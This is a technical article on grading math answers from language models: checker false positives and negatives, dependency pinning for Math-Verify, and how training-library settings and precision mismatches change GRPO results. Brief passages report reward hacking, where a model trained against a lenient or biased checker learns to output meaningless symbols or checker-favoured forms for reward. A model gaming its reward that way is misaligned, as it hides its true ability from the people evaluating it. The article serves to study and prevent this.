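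The labels also show that Math-Verify accepts some wrong answers. People judged 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent to the reference, and o3 made at most 10 mistakes on these, so Math-Verify had accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The researchers chose equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, so the sample doesn't show how common such false positives are. Still, the near-perfect precision in the table above may not carry over to more complicated answers.

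*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as checkers lean towards accepting wrong ones. In one of the studies, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, including a language model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

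The effect on a score depends on the model under evaluation. The earlier formula, *a*(1 − *f*), with *a* for the model's true accuracy and *f* for the checker's false-negative rate, assumed no false positives. With a false-positive rate *p*, it becomes

measured score = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*p*

Suppose one model solves 30% of the problems and another solves 80%. With the error rates from that study, the rule-based checker would give them scores of 26.9% and 71.7%, and the language-model checker would give them 48.7% and 73.8%. The true gap of 50 points would shrink to about 45 points with the rule-based checker and 25 with the language-model checker. For the stronger model, the two checkers' scores would differ by only about two points, because many of the language-model checker's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

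Other language models do much better. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared checkers with human labels and found that Qwen3-32B judged 97.6% of numerical answers and 94.0% of algebraic expressions correctly. On a harder set, its accuracy fell to 69.0% and 81.8%, below Math-Verify's 76.2% and 83.0%. But the researchers had built the harder set from cases on which five language models, including Qwen3-32B, disagreed. About 71% of the answers in that set were wrong, which favours a strict checker.

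Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b as a checker on artificial AIME and MATH-500 cases. All three of its errors involved empty answers. An evaluator can reject empty answers with a line of code before calling the language model.

A language model used as a checker can also mark a meaningless answer as correct. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted a symbol such as "{" in place of an answer 29.7% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B did so only 0.4% of the time. These errors are most dangerous when the checker supplies training rewards, because the model being trained can learn to produce such symbols.

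They also tested a combined approach, in which a language model checks only the answers that Math-Verify rejects. On MATH, adding a small model trained for checking raised recall from 0.951 to 0.996 and lowered precision only from 0.999 to 0.997. The small model alone had a recall of 0.983. The combination needs less computing time than sending every answer to a language model, but it can't correct Math-Verify's false positives, because the language model never receives them.

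A language model also makes the grading harder to reproduce, because everything that can change a model's responses can change its verdicts too.

### Why a higher score doesn't prove that a checker is better

The Math-Verify README calls the program the most accurate evaluator, citing scores of 0.0802 with the harness's checker, 0.1288 with Qwen's and 0.1328 with Math-Verify. The scores alone can't establish that the increase is genuine, because a checker that accepted every answer would give a score of 1. But much of the increase probably is genuine, because the old checkers rejected so many correct answers.

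Checking only for symbolic equivalence can cause false positives when a question requires an answer in a particular form. One MATH problem, which Zhang, Li and Fan use as an example, is to factor 36 − 4x² completely. The reference answer is 4(3 − x)(3 + x), and −4(x − 3)(x + 3) is also correct. A checker that tests only whether the difference between the model's answer and the reference simplifies to zero accepts both. It would also accept 36 − 4x², so a model could get the point by copying the expression from the question.

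The Qwen3 comparison lists x² − 2x + 1, where the reference answer was (x − 1)², among the correct answers that Math-Verify recovered. If the question asked for a factored form, that answer should have been marked wrong. A language model used as a grader can make the same mistake if its instructions don't address form. The grading prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to treat x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) as equal, with no exception for factoring questions.

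An evaluator can search the benchmark for problems containing words such as "factor", "expand", "simplify", "exact" and "round", and review the answers to those problems by hand or write an extra rule for them. The checker in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) already accounts for the requested format when the answer is an angle, percentage or matrix. For whole-number problems, it rejects responses that give several conflicting answers.

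Rounding tolerances can also let wrong answers through. Xin tested a checker that accepts any number x within 0.01% of the reference answer y:

|x − y| ≤ 0.0001 × |y|

When the reference answer is 10,000, the checker allows an error of 1, so it accepts 10,001. In Xin's tests, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the reference answer was smaller. AIME answers never exceed 999, so this fault can't affect them, but it can affect MATH and GSM8K.

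### Should following the format count?

Before the leaderboard switched to Math-Verify, its maintainers defended the strict extraction rule. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed questioned that model's low math score. A maintainer replied that the model hadn't used the required sentence, so even its correct answers didn't count. The maintainers expected a capable model to copy the sentence from the five solved examples in the prompt.

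In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes objected that users care whether the answer is right. The maintainers replied that users also need models to follow examples, for instance when writing data in a fixed format, and that failing to do so can be a sign that a model was overfit to other formats during training.

Following a format is a useful skill, but a single score can't show whether a model lacks that skill or can't do the math. Qwen3-8B's 18.55% mostly reflects a missing "Answer:" line rather than poor math ability. It is clearer to report the share of correct answers, extracted with flexible rules, separately from the share of responses that follow the requested format.

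This applies only to formats that the evaluator added. If the problem itself requires a factored expression or a rounded number, the form is part of the correct answer, and an answer in the wrong form should fail.

### Choosing a checker

A few artificial tests can rule out a bad checker before anyone labels a response. The evaluator can submit each reference answer in a box as if it were a response, then repeat this with a full stop or a line break after the answer. The checker should accept all of these, but reject an empty box and any whole-number reference answer increased by 1.

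The next step is to run the remaining checkers on the same saved responses and label by hand a random sample of the responses where their results differ. The person labelling should see the question, the reference answer and the response, but not which checker accepted it. It is worth having two people label each answer. Aggarwal and colleagues dropped 32 of their 200 cases because their annotators disagreed or weren't sure.

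Suppose checker A accepts 1,700 of 2,000 responses and checker B accepts 1,790, for scores of 85.0% and 89.5%. They disagree on 130 responses, and the labels are:

| Responses | Number | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted only by A | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Accepted only by B | 110 | 100 | 10 |

On these responses, A has 100 false negatives and 15 false positives, while B has 5 false negatives and 10 false positives, so B is the better checker on both types of error. But if 60 of the 110 answers that only B accepted had been wrong, each checker would have made 65 errors, and B would still have given the model the higher score.

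If there are too many disagreements to label, the evaluator can label 50 from each row and scale the results up to the size of the row. Each model needs its own sample because a checker that works well for one model may miss another's answers, as the leaderboard's old checker did with DeepSeek's boxed answers.

Disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both checkers make, such as accepting an unfactored polynomial when the problem asks for factored form. The evaluator should therefore also label some answers that both checkers accepted and some that both rejected. If the checkers made no mistakes on 50 answers from one of these groups, their error rate in that group could still be as high as about 6%.

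Some disputed verdicts result from problems in the benchmark rather than the checker. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes an analysis that sorted 80 disputed verdicts into checker errors, ambiguous reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and likely mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Changing the checker fixes only the first group. For the others, the evaluator has to correct the benchmark or exclude the question for every model.

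The evaluator should then choose a checker based on its two error counts and fix its version and settings, because updates can change which answers it accepts. The evaluator should use that checker to regrade the saved responses of every model in the comparison.

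## Pinning and upgrading the checker's libraries

Math-Verify depends on three other packages for much of its functionality, so pinning its version alone doesn't pin the whole checker. Two evaluators using the same evaluation code and the same version of Math-Verify can therefore still grade the same response differently.

### Four packages in a chain

Math-Verify finds the answer in the response and makes the final comparison. In between, latex2sympy2_extended translates the LaTeX into a SymPy expression. Its parser comes from ANTLR, a tool that builds parsers from grammar rules, and needs a small library called the ANTLR runtime. SymPy does the algebra.

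Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. Without a pin, Python's installer, pip, keeps a suitable version if one is already on the machine, or downloads the newest one that fits. The parser package described in *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0* (Kydlíček, 2026) requires SymPy, in any version, and an ANTLR runtime from 4.9.3 to 4.13.2. Pip will therefore normally leave an old copy of SymPy in place, but install the newest version on a machine that has none.

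The ANTLR range is also too wide. The PyPI page for *latex2sympy2_extended* lists only three supported runtimes (4.9.3, 4.11.0 and 4.13.2), but the range allows others in between, such as 4.12.0. The Math-Verify README recommends always specifying the runtime. Xin pinned it to 4.13.2 for the audit of checkers because behaviour differs between runtimes, but didn't measure by how much.

The installation date also matters if a setup script doesn't specify version numbers. PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* lists version 0.9.0 as released on 10 January 2026, and piwheels' *latex2sympy2-extended* gives the same date for version 1.11.0 of the parser. Such a script would have installed the older versions of both on 9 January and the newer versions on 11 January.

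An evaluator can prevent this by pinning all four packages, for example:

```
math-verify==0.9.0
latex2sympy2_extended==1.11.0
antlr4-python3-runtime==4.13.2
sympy==1.13.3
```

### Changes in Math-Verify that can alter a verdict

Hugging Face published 15 versions of Math-Verify in its first six weeks, four of them on 4 February 2025, and only two in the following year. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the changes from 0.4.0 to 0.8.0. These are the ones most likely to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one or the reverse:

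| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.4.0 | Compares inequalities with intervals, and ordered lists with sets |
| 0.4.0 | Corrects the handling of percent signs |
| 0.4.1 | No longer merges unconnected boxed answers |
| 0.6.2 | Reads numbers with a decimal comma, such as 0,125 |
| 0.6.2 | Applies one time limit to the whole search for an answer |
| 0.8.0 | Changes how it reads boxes with units, percent signs or several values |

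The rule for responses with several boxes changed repeatedly. If a model wrote `\boxed{1}`, noticed a mistake and then wrote `\boxed{2}`, version 0.4.0 read the answer as the set {1, 2}, which doesn't match a reference answer of 2. Version 0.4.1 fixed this, but the fix could cause a correct response to be marked wrong if the question has two solutions and the model boxes them in separate sentences.

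Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1, which can cause problems when a question asks for a percentage and the reference answer is a bare 10. Whether the checker accepts 10% then depends on its settings as well as its version. In Xin's tests of version 0.9.0, Math-Verify accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign when it was set to look for LaTeX, and none when it was set to look only for plain expressions.

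The answer 0,5 can mean one half, written with a European decimal comma, or a list of the two roots 0 and 5. A checker version that correctly reads decimal commas may misread such lists, so both are worth testing.

According to its README, *Math-Verify* accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is 1 < x < 2, but by default rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference answer is (1, 2). Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could get credit for copying it. The `allow_set_relation_comp` setting makes the program accept matches in both directions.

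The new time limit can also lower a score. Math-Verify tries several possible answers in a response until one of them parses. Suppose the first three each take two seconds and fail, the fourth is correct, and the limit is five seconds. The program would reach the fourth when each attempt had its own limit, but with one limit for all of them, it runs out of time during the third. A slow CPU makes this more likely.

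Version 0.8.0 also hides most error messages by default, so seeing fewer warnings after an upgrade doesn't mean the parser fails less often. The new raise_on_error option makes the failures visible again.

The release notes can't replace a test, because their version numbers don't quite match the packages. The notes describe versions 0.5.3 and 0.6.2, which PyPI doesn't list, and omit 0.9.0. The 0.7.0 package appeared on PyPI in February 2025, four months before the notes for 0.7.0.

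### The effect of a new SymPy version

According to SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.13*, earlier versions treated the decimal 2.0 and the whole number 2 as equal when compared with `==`. Since 1.13 they are unequal, and so are two decimals stored with different precision. A checker that relied on `==` alone would accept 2.0 for 2 with SymPy 1.12 and reject it with 1.13.

Math-Verify has its numerical and symbolic comparisons to fall back on, so the change may rarely affect its verdicts.

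A faster SymPy can also change verdicts, since a comparison that used to hit the time limit may now finish. Version 1.13 inverts a 19-by-19 integer matrix about 10,000 times as fast as before, but matrices in MATH answers are much smaller, so few verdicts should depend on this speedup.

No published study appears to have measured how much changing only the SymPy or parser version affects a MATH score. The closest figure is from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), where adding a SymPy comparison to string matching raised accuracy on MATH by around 1%. Upgrading SymPy should usually have a smaller effect than adding it did.

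That reasoning doesn't apply to the parser. Switching to Math-Verify added 18.2 points to Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score, and much of that gain could disappear if the parser stopped reading LaTeX.

### Developers who ran into version problems

AReaL, a system for training reasoning models, used to run its answer checker in a separate Python environment with SymPy 1.12 and ANTLR runtime 4.11.1. The checker read answers from one temporary file and wrote its verdicts to another, so the rest of the system could use different libraries. inclusionAI's *[Bug] Fix the dependency of a virtual environment for sympy==1.12* records the removal of this environment. It shows that the developers needed a particular version of SymPy, but it reports no scores and doesn't explain why they chose 1.12 or what went wrong with other versions.

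The old setup pinned SymPy and ANTLR but not the parser, which it took from the current state of a Qwen code repository. The new setup avoids this problem by using a copy of the parser in AReaL's own repository, but its installation command no longer names a SymPy version.

AReaL's old grading code shows how a broken library can go unnoticed. It tried three parsers in turn, ignored any errors, and kept the answer as plain text if all three failed. With an incompatible ANTLR runtime, an evaluation could therefore finish even though the checker was comparing most LaTeX answers as strings.

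An upgrade can also be harmless. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found only trivial differences between Math-Verify 0.5.2 and 0.6.0. Hugging Face released those versions 12 days apart, so the result is weak evidence about larger upgrades.

In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran Nvidia's AceMath-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-Hard with the latest lm-evaluation-harness code and couldn't reproduce the model's Open LLM Leaderboard score. The seven subject scores in the post add up to 392 correct answers out of 1,324, or 29.6%. The user asked for the exact version and command the leaderboard had used, and the only reply suggested a glitch.

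The post doesn't give the leaderboard's score, so the size of the gap is unknown. One likely cause is that the user's results came from the harness's exact-match measure, while the leaderboard had moved to Math-Verify. The prompts may have differed too. The user's run showed the model four solved examples, while Hugging Face describes five, and the command didn't turn on the chat template. The user had saved the responses, so regrading them with Math-Verify would have tested the first explanation without running the model again.

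A fault in the code that calls Math-Verify can matter more than the library's version. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave lm-evaluation-harness the reference solutions from MATH as if a model had written them. The harness's Math-Verify score was about 70% instead of 100%. They and the harness's developers fixed the fault, and the paper warns that scores on the harness's `math_minerva` task from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

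In that case, pinning would have reproduced the same faulty scores every time, so an evaluator needs to test even a pinned checker.

### Does Math-Verify accept `\dfrac{1}{4}`?

The January 2026 audit in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* found that Math-Verify rejects `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference answer is `\frac{1}{4}`. But the May 2026 comparison on Qwen3 responses found that it accepts such pairs.

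Settings alone could explain the conflict. Xin tested `\dfrac{1}{2}` against `\frac{1}{2}` with one version of Math-Verify (0.9.0) and one ANTLR runtime. Math-Verify accepted the pair when set to extract LaTeX but rejected it when set to extract only plain expressions. Across 4,146 rewritten fractions, apparently of the same kind, it made no errors with the LaTeX setting and rejected 93.8% with the plain setting.

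Math-Verify normally looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions, but according to its README, it extracts LaTeX only when it appears between delimiters, such as dollar signs or a `\boxed{}` command. If a model's answer lacks these delimiters, Math-Verify is left with only the search for plain expressions, even when the evaluator has chosen the right settings.

This could easily have happened in the January audit. The researchers asked instruction-tuned models to return their answers in a JSON field, and used a small language model to convert the other models' answers to the same format. Such a field may contain `\dfrac{1}{4}` with no delimiters. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers added delimiters, or which version and settings they used.

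The audit's scores fit this explanation. It counted a MATH-500 question as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On that measure, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 95.2% with another checker and 89.4% with Math-Verify. So on at least 29 questions, Math-Verify rejected all 20 attempts while the other checker accepted at least one. Either a consistent problem with the input or false positives from the other checker would produce that pattern. Missing delimiters can't explain all the differences between the checkers, since Qwen3-14B scored 6.4 points higher with Math-Verify.

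A version difference could explain the rejection, because the audit appeared in the same month as version 0.9.0 and may well have used an older one. Missing delimiters are a more likely cause, since they can produce the rejection in the newest version too.

Comparing the two fractions with and without a box, in both 0.8.0 and 0.9.0, takes four quick checks and could settle the question. The delimiters are responsible if the boxed pair passes and the bare pair fails in both versions, while the version is responsible if the boxed pair passes only in 0.9.0.

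*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* avoids both problems. Before calling Math-Verify, its checker rewrites `\dfrac` as `\frac`, and it tries each answer with and without delimiters. It accepts the answer if any combination matches. This makes it less likely to reject correct answers but gives wrong answers more chances to match.

### Testing an upgrade on 500 saved responses

Suppose an evaluator has saved one response to each MATH-500 problem, graded them with Math-Verify 0.8.0, and wants to move to 0.9.0. The evaluator first creates two Python environments, one with the old versions of all four packages and one with the new, and then grades the same 500 responses in both with the same settings.

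Grading the responses twice in each environment shows whether any verdicts change without an upgrade. If one does, a timeout is the first thing to suspect. The old environment should also reproduce the verdicts from the original evaluation. If it doesn't, the record of the old versions is incomplete.

In this invented example, the old version accepts 410 responses (82.0%) and the new one 417 (83.4%). The difference of seven conceals 13 changed verdicts, which the evaluator lists with the question, the reference answer, the end of the response and the answer that each version extracted. Someone who doesn't know which version accepted which answer then labels all 13:

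| Change in verdict | Responses | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected before, accepted now | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Accepted before, rejected now | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The old version was wrong on 10 of these responses (nine false negatives and one false positive). The new version is wrong on three, two of which are new false negatives. If both of those responses put a pair of roots in separate boxes, for example, the evaluator can write a rule for that case and run the test again.

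To find which library caused a change, the evaluator can add a third environment with the old Math-Verify and parser but the new SymPy. If a verdict there differs from the one in the old environment, SymPy caused the change. Repeating this test on several models would provide the missing measurement of SymPy's effect on MATH scores. Math-Verify and its parser are best upgraded together, since Hugging Face usually releases them as a pair.

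If no verdict changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.6% for responses of this kind. Each model in a comparison needs its own test. An evaluator with more than 500 saved responses can use them all.

The evaluator should then report both scores, in this case 82.0% with version 0.8.0 and 83.4% with 0.9.0. Readers can compare the old score with earlier results, and without it they could mistake the 1.4-point rise for an improvement in the model.

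## Accounting for the training library

A training library, such as TRL, verl or OpenRLHF, adjusts a model's weights to make the model better at a task. Upgrading the library can change the model itself, whereas upgrading an answer checker can change only the model's score. Two libraries following the same published recipe can also produce different weights, and if the resulting models get different scores, both scores may be right. People may then credit a new training method with a gain that came from the library.

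### Reinforcement learning on math problems

Many models learn to solve math problems through reinforcement learning, which repeats a cycle. An inference engine, often vLLM or SGLang, generates several solutions to each problem. An answer checker gives each solution a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer, the part of the library that updates the weights, then makes the tokens in the better solutions more probable and those in the worse solutions less probable. The engine loads the new weights before the next cycle.

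A popular algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), judges each solution against the others for the same problem. In a simple version, a solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

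### Two probabilities for the same token

The trainer has to calculate the probability of every token in a solution, although the engine has already done so. The engine writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole solution at once with different kernels, so their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap for each token as

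δ = log π − log μ

where π is the trainer's probability and μ is the engine's, for the same weights and the same preceding text.

This gap biases the update. Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 50% and the trainer gives it 40%. The token appears in about 50 of 100 solutions, but at the trainer's probability it would appear in only 40, so it has too much influence on the update. The remedy is to multiply each appearance by π/μ, here 0.8, which brings 50 back to 40. For a whole solution y with advantage A, the corrected update is the average of

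(π(y) / μ(y)) × A(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more probable. Without the ratio, the update is biased.

The ratio for a solution is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can become very large or very small. If δ were 0.001 for every token, a 3,000-token solution would have a ratio of e³, or about 20. In practice many of the gaps cancel, but the ratios for long solutions are still erratic. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the ratio at a chosen limit, while masked importance sampling drops any solution whose ratio exceeds the limit.

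*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the usual implementations of these corrections increase the compute needed for training by about 25%. It also points out that even a corrected update improves the model as the trainer computes it, while users and evaluators run it on an inference engine.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists retokenization, along with rounding, as a source of the mismatch. Retokenization occurs when the trainer splits a solution into different tokens from those the engine generated. Passing the token IDs to the trainer prevents this. The engine may also be using older weights than the trainer if the library lets it keep generating during updates.

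### Matching the trainer to the engine

The most thorough remedy is to make both programs do exactly the same arithmetic. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how vLLM's developers did this with TorchTitan, a training program. They checked every kernel that the two programs use to calculate probabilities and made TorchTitan use vLLM's batch-invariant versions. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K for 100 steps. With bit-identical arithmetic, the model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels, but the run took 2.4 times as long. The post doesn't quantify the gain in reward or report a benchmark score.

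Switching both programs from BF16 to FP16 reduces the mismatch without slowing training. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole solutions was about 24 times smaller in FP16. For their main training test, they used DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B and the 1,460 MATH problems that it solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should eventually get it to solve nearly all of them.

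In BF16, plain GRPO collapsed early, and masked importance sampling was the only correction tested that stayed stable. It reached 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% for FP16 training. Five points on AIME is one and a half questions, so that gap is weak evidence on its own. But FP16 also made training more stable with other algorithms and larger models, including Qwen3 14B.

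The number format during evaluation probably doesn't explain the gain. Before training, the same model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16, averaged over 32 responses per question.

FP16 has a narrow range, so very small updates can become zero. Training libraries avoid this by multiplying the updates by a large factor, then dividing by the same factor before changing the weights. Qi and colleagues warn that extremely large models may still produce numbers too big for the format.

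Using a more precise number format in only the trainer or only the inference engine can make training worse. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, trained Qwen3 0.6B to write as little as possible. The reward was minus the number of tokens, so the best possible reward was −1. vLLM ran in BF16. When the trainer also used BF16, the reward rose from −109 to −20 in 100 steps. When the trainer used FP32, the default, the reward stayed between −101 and −96.

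They traced the failure to a limit in GRPO that keeps the model from changing too fast. The trainer divides a token's current probability by the probability it had when the engine generated it. Once this ratio passes 1.2, the trainer stops making the token more probable. But if the engine calculated 0.20 and the trainer calculates 0.25 from the same weights, the ratio is already 1.25 before any training update. The trainer then skips the token, an error they call "phantom clipping". By step 50, the mismatch had changed the ratio by more than 10% for a quarter of the tokens. They fixed the problem by calculating the ratio in BF16 and leaving the rest of training in FP32.

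They conclude that training fails when the two formats differ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is too low to overcome the mismatch. But one of their runs used BF16 throughout and still failed at the lower of two learning rates. That run also stored the weights in BF16, which may be too coarse to record such small updates.

| Change | Model | Training task | Effect on training reward | Effect on benchmark accuracy |
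|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical arithmetic in vLLM and TorchTitan | Qwen3 1.7B | GSM8K | Higher, no figure given | Not reported |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 1,460 MATH problems | 99% correct instead of 95% | 39% on AIME 2024 instead of 34% |
| BF16 instead of FP32 in TRL's trainer | Qwen3 0.6B | Short responses | −20 instead of about −96 | Not reported |

A higher training reward doesn't guarantee a higher benchmark score, because a model can get better at its training problems without getting better at new ones. The TRL experiment shows how a mismatch can stop learning, but it didn't involve math, so it doesn't show how many points a math model would lose.

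### Correct solutions that earn no reward

Checker errors can also change the weights. If one of eight solutions is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If three are correct and the checker accepts only one, the other two correct solutions each get an advantage of −0.125, so the update makes them less probable.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses with a boxed answer that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, so it doesn't measure what share of all correct answers the checker rejected. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was wording, such as "odd" where the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants".

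Qwen2.5 7B was then trained on hard problems with this checker. Early in training, the checker found no correct solution for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when the language models checked the answers. About 15% of the problems therefore contributed nothing to training even though Qwen had solved them at least once.

TinyV, their remedy, is a small language model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It made training about 6% more expensive. The table compares models whose rewards came from Prime Verifier alone with models trained using both checkers, in percent:

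| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5 7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH-500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |

The large gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the team chose because their answers are hard to check. On MATH-500, each model gained one point, or five questions. On each of the other two benchmarks, one model gained and the other lost. The team also selected training problems that cause false negatives, so the benefit would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set. But they graded MATH-500 with Prime Verifier, which may have missed some of the TinyV models' correct answers.

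*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tested the effect of random checker errors by adding them on purpose. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO three times in each condition and averaged the scores on six benchmarks. The average was 48.4% without added errors, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

With *f* for the false-negative rate and *p* for the false-positive rate, Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the learning signal by

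1 − *f* − *p*

Both kinds of error should therefore weaken the signal equally, but in the experiment false positives lowered the score by about a point more than false negatives did. The formula describes the average signal and doesn't necessarily predict the final score. With three runs per condition, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

Xin points out that real checkers don't make mistakes at random. If a checker rejects every answer written as an interval, training with it may teach the model to write inequalities instead. The model could then score higher with that checker than with another, without being better at math.

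### One recipe in two libraries

A published recipe rarely specifies every setting, and the rest usually keep the training library's defaults. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces changes to the code of seven such libraries. By default, for example, TRL does not penalize the trained model for drifting from the original, and it applies truncated importance sampling when vLLM generates the solutions.

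In August 2025, TRL also began averaging the training loss over tokens by default. Suppose one solution has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. If a library averages within each solution first, both solutions count equally, so each token in the short one has ten times the weight of a token in the long one. If it averages over all the tokens, every token has the same weight, so the long solution counts ten times as much as the short one. The same script could therefore train a different model after an upgrade.

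Other libraries have changed too. verl changed the default for `entropy_coeff`, which controls a bonus for varied output, to zero on 30 May 2025, according to its *Algorithm Baselines*. NeMo-RL, Nvidia's library, corrected how it calculates the drift penalty, which affects every run that uses that penalty.

Changing the training library may also change the reward checker. According to *MATH-Beyond* (2025), the checker in TRL takes the first answer in a response, while the one in verl takes the last. If a model boxes a wrong answer and then corrects it, verl would reward the response and TRL would not.

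Few experiments show how much the choice of library matters. Qi and colleagues ran the same algorithms in verl and another library, Oat. In BF16, plain GRPO's accuracy on the training problems peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat before it collapsed. They suspect the difference comes from the software each library uses to spread the work over several GPUs. Before the comparison, they had found and fixed a bug in verl's version of the algorithm. The 11-point gap is in training accuracy, so it doesn't measure a difference in benchmark scores.

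The verl project publishes benchmark scores for the same model and training method with different trainers. After GRPO training, Qwen2 7B Instruct scored 89% on GSM8K with the standard setup, 89.8% with a trainer called FSDP2 and 89.6% with Megatron. These scores differ by at most 0.8 points, or about 11 questions, which could be due to chance alone. However, all three trainers run inside verl, so they share much of the surrounding code.

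In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with two versions of verl, 0.7.0.dev and 0.8.0.dev. They compared GRPO with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's token probabilities, and tested the trained models on AIME and AMC problems. GRPO did better in both versions, even though the distillation code had changed. This supports the ranking of the two methods but doesn't show that either method's score stayed the same.

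No published experiment appears to have run one recipe in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF and compared the resulting models on MATH or GSM8K. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compared TRL and verl on GSM8K, but only for speed. It found that verl was about twice as fast, which could matter if a recipe limits training time instead of the number of steps.

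User reports don't fill this gap. Pan screened 7,075 discussion threads about the seven libraries and found 48 reports of failed training, 12 of which named the mismatch between trainer and engine. Users would probably never report a run that finishes with a slightly worse model.

### Comparing trained models

The evaluator should export every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), including the starting model, and score them all outside the training library with one fixed software stack. A library's built-in test has its own prompt, length limit and checker. According to the training library verl, some of its GSM8K scores count only answers after the marker `####`, and more flexible extraction might raise them.

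Suppose library A's built-in test gives its model 78% and library B's gives its model 74%. If the two models score 76.5% and 76% on the fixed stack, most of the gap came from the built-in tests. If they still score 78% and 74%, the models themselves probably differ, but the difference could come from the library, a setting or luck in training.

To rule out settings as the cause of a difference between libraries, the evaluator has to compare the values each library actually used, since a configuration file may omit defaults. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) made this comparison when it re-ran a published GRPO recipe on MATH problems. It found several differences, some caused by moving from several GPUs to one, so it doesn't present its results as an exact reproduction.

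Only repeated training can show how much luck matters. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO and with a variant, Cue-GRPO, using three seeds for each. It then tested the models on AIME with 256 responses per question. The Pass@1 scores, in percent, were:

| Training seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

With seed 42, which the paper used for its main experiment, Cue-GRPO leads by a full point. With the other two seeds it is behind, and the averages differ by only about 0.1 points. More responses from the seed-42 models would have measured their one-point gap more precisely without revealing that it depended on the seed. (The variant did lead with all three seeds on another measure, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.)

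If an evaluator trains a model *n* times and evaluates each result *k* times, the standard deviation of the overall average is

√(s_t² / *n* + s_e² / (*n* × *k*))

where s_t is the standard deviation between training runs and s_e is the standard deviation between evaluations of the same checkpoint. Suppose these are 1.5 and 2 points. Evaluating one training run 100 times leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while evaluating three training runs five times each reduces it to about 1.0. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) follows the second plan, with three training runs, five evaluations of each and eight responses per question in every evaluation. It reports the spread between training runs, which is the figure readers need to judge a training method.

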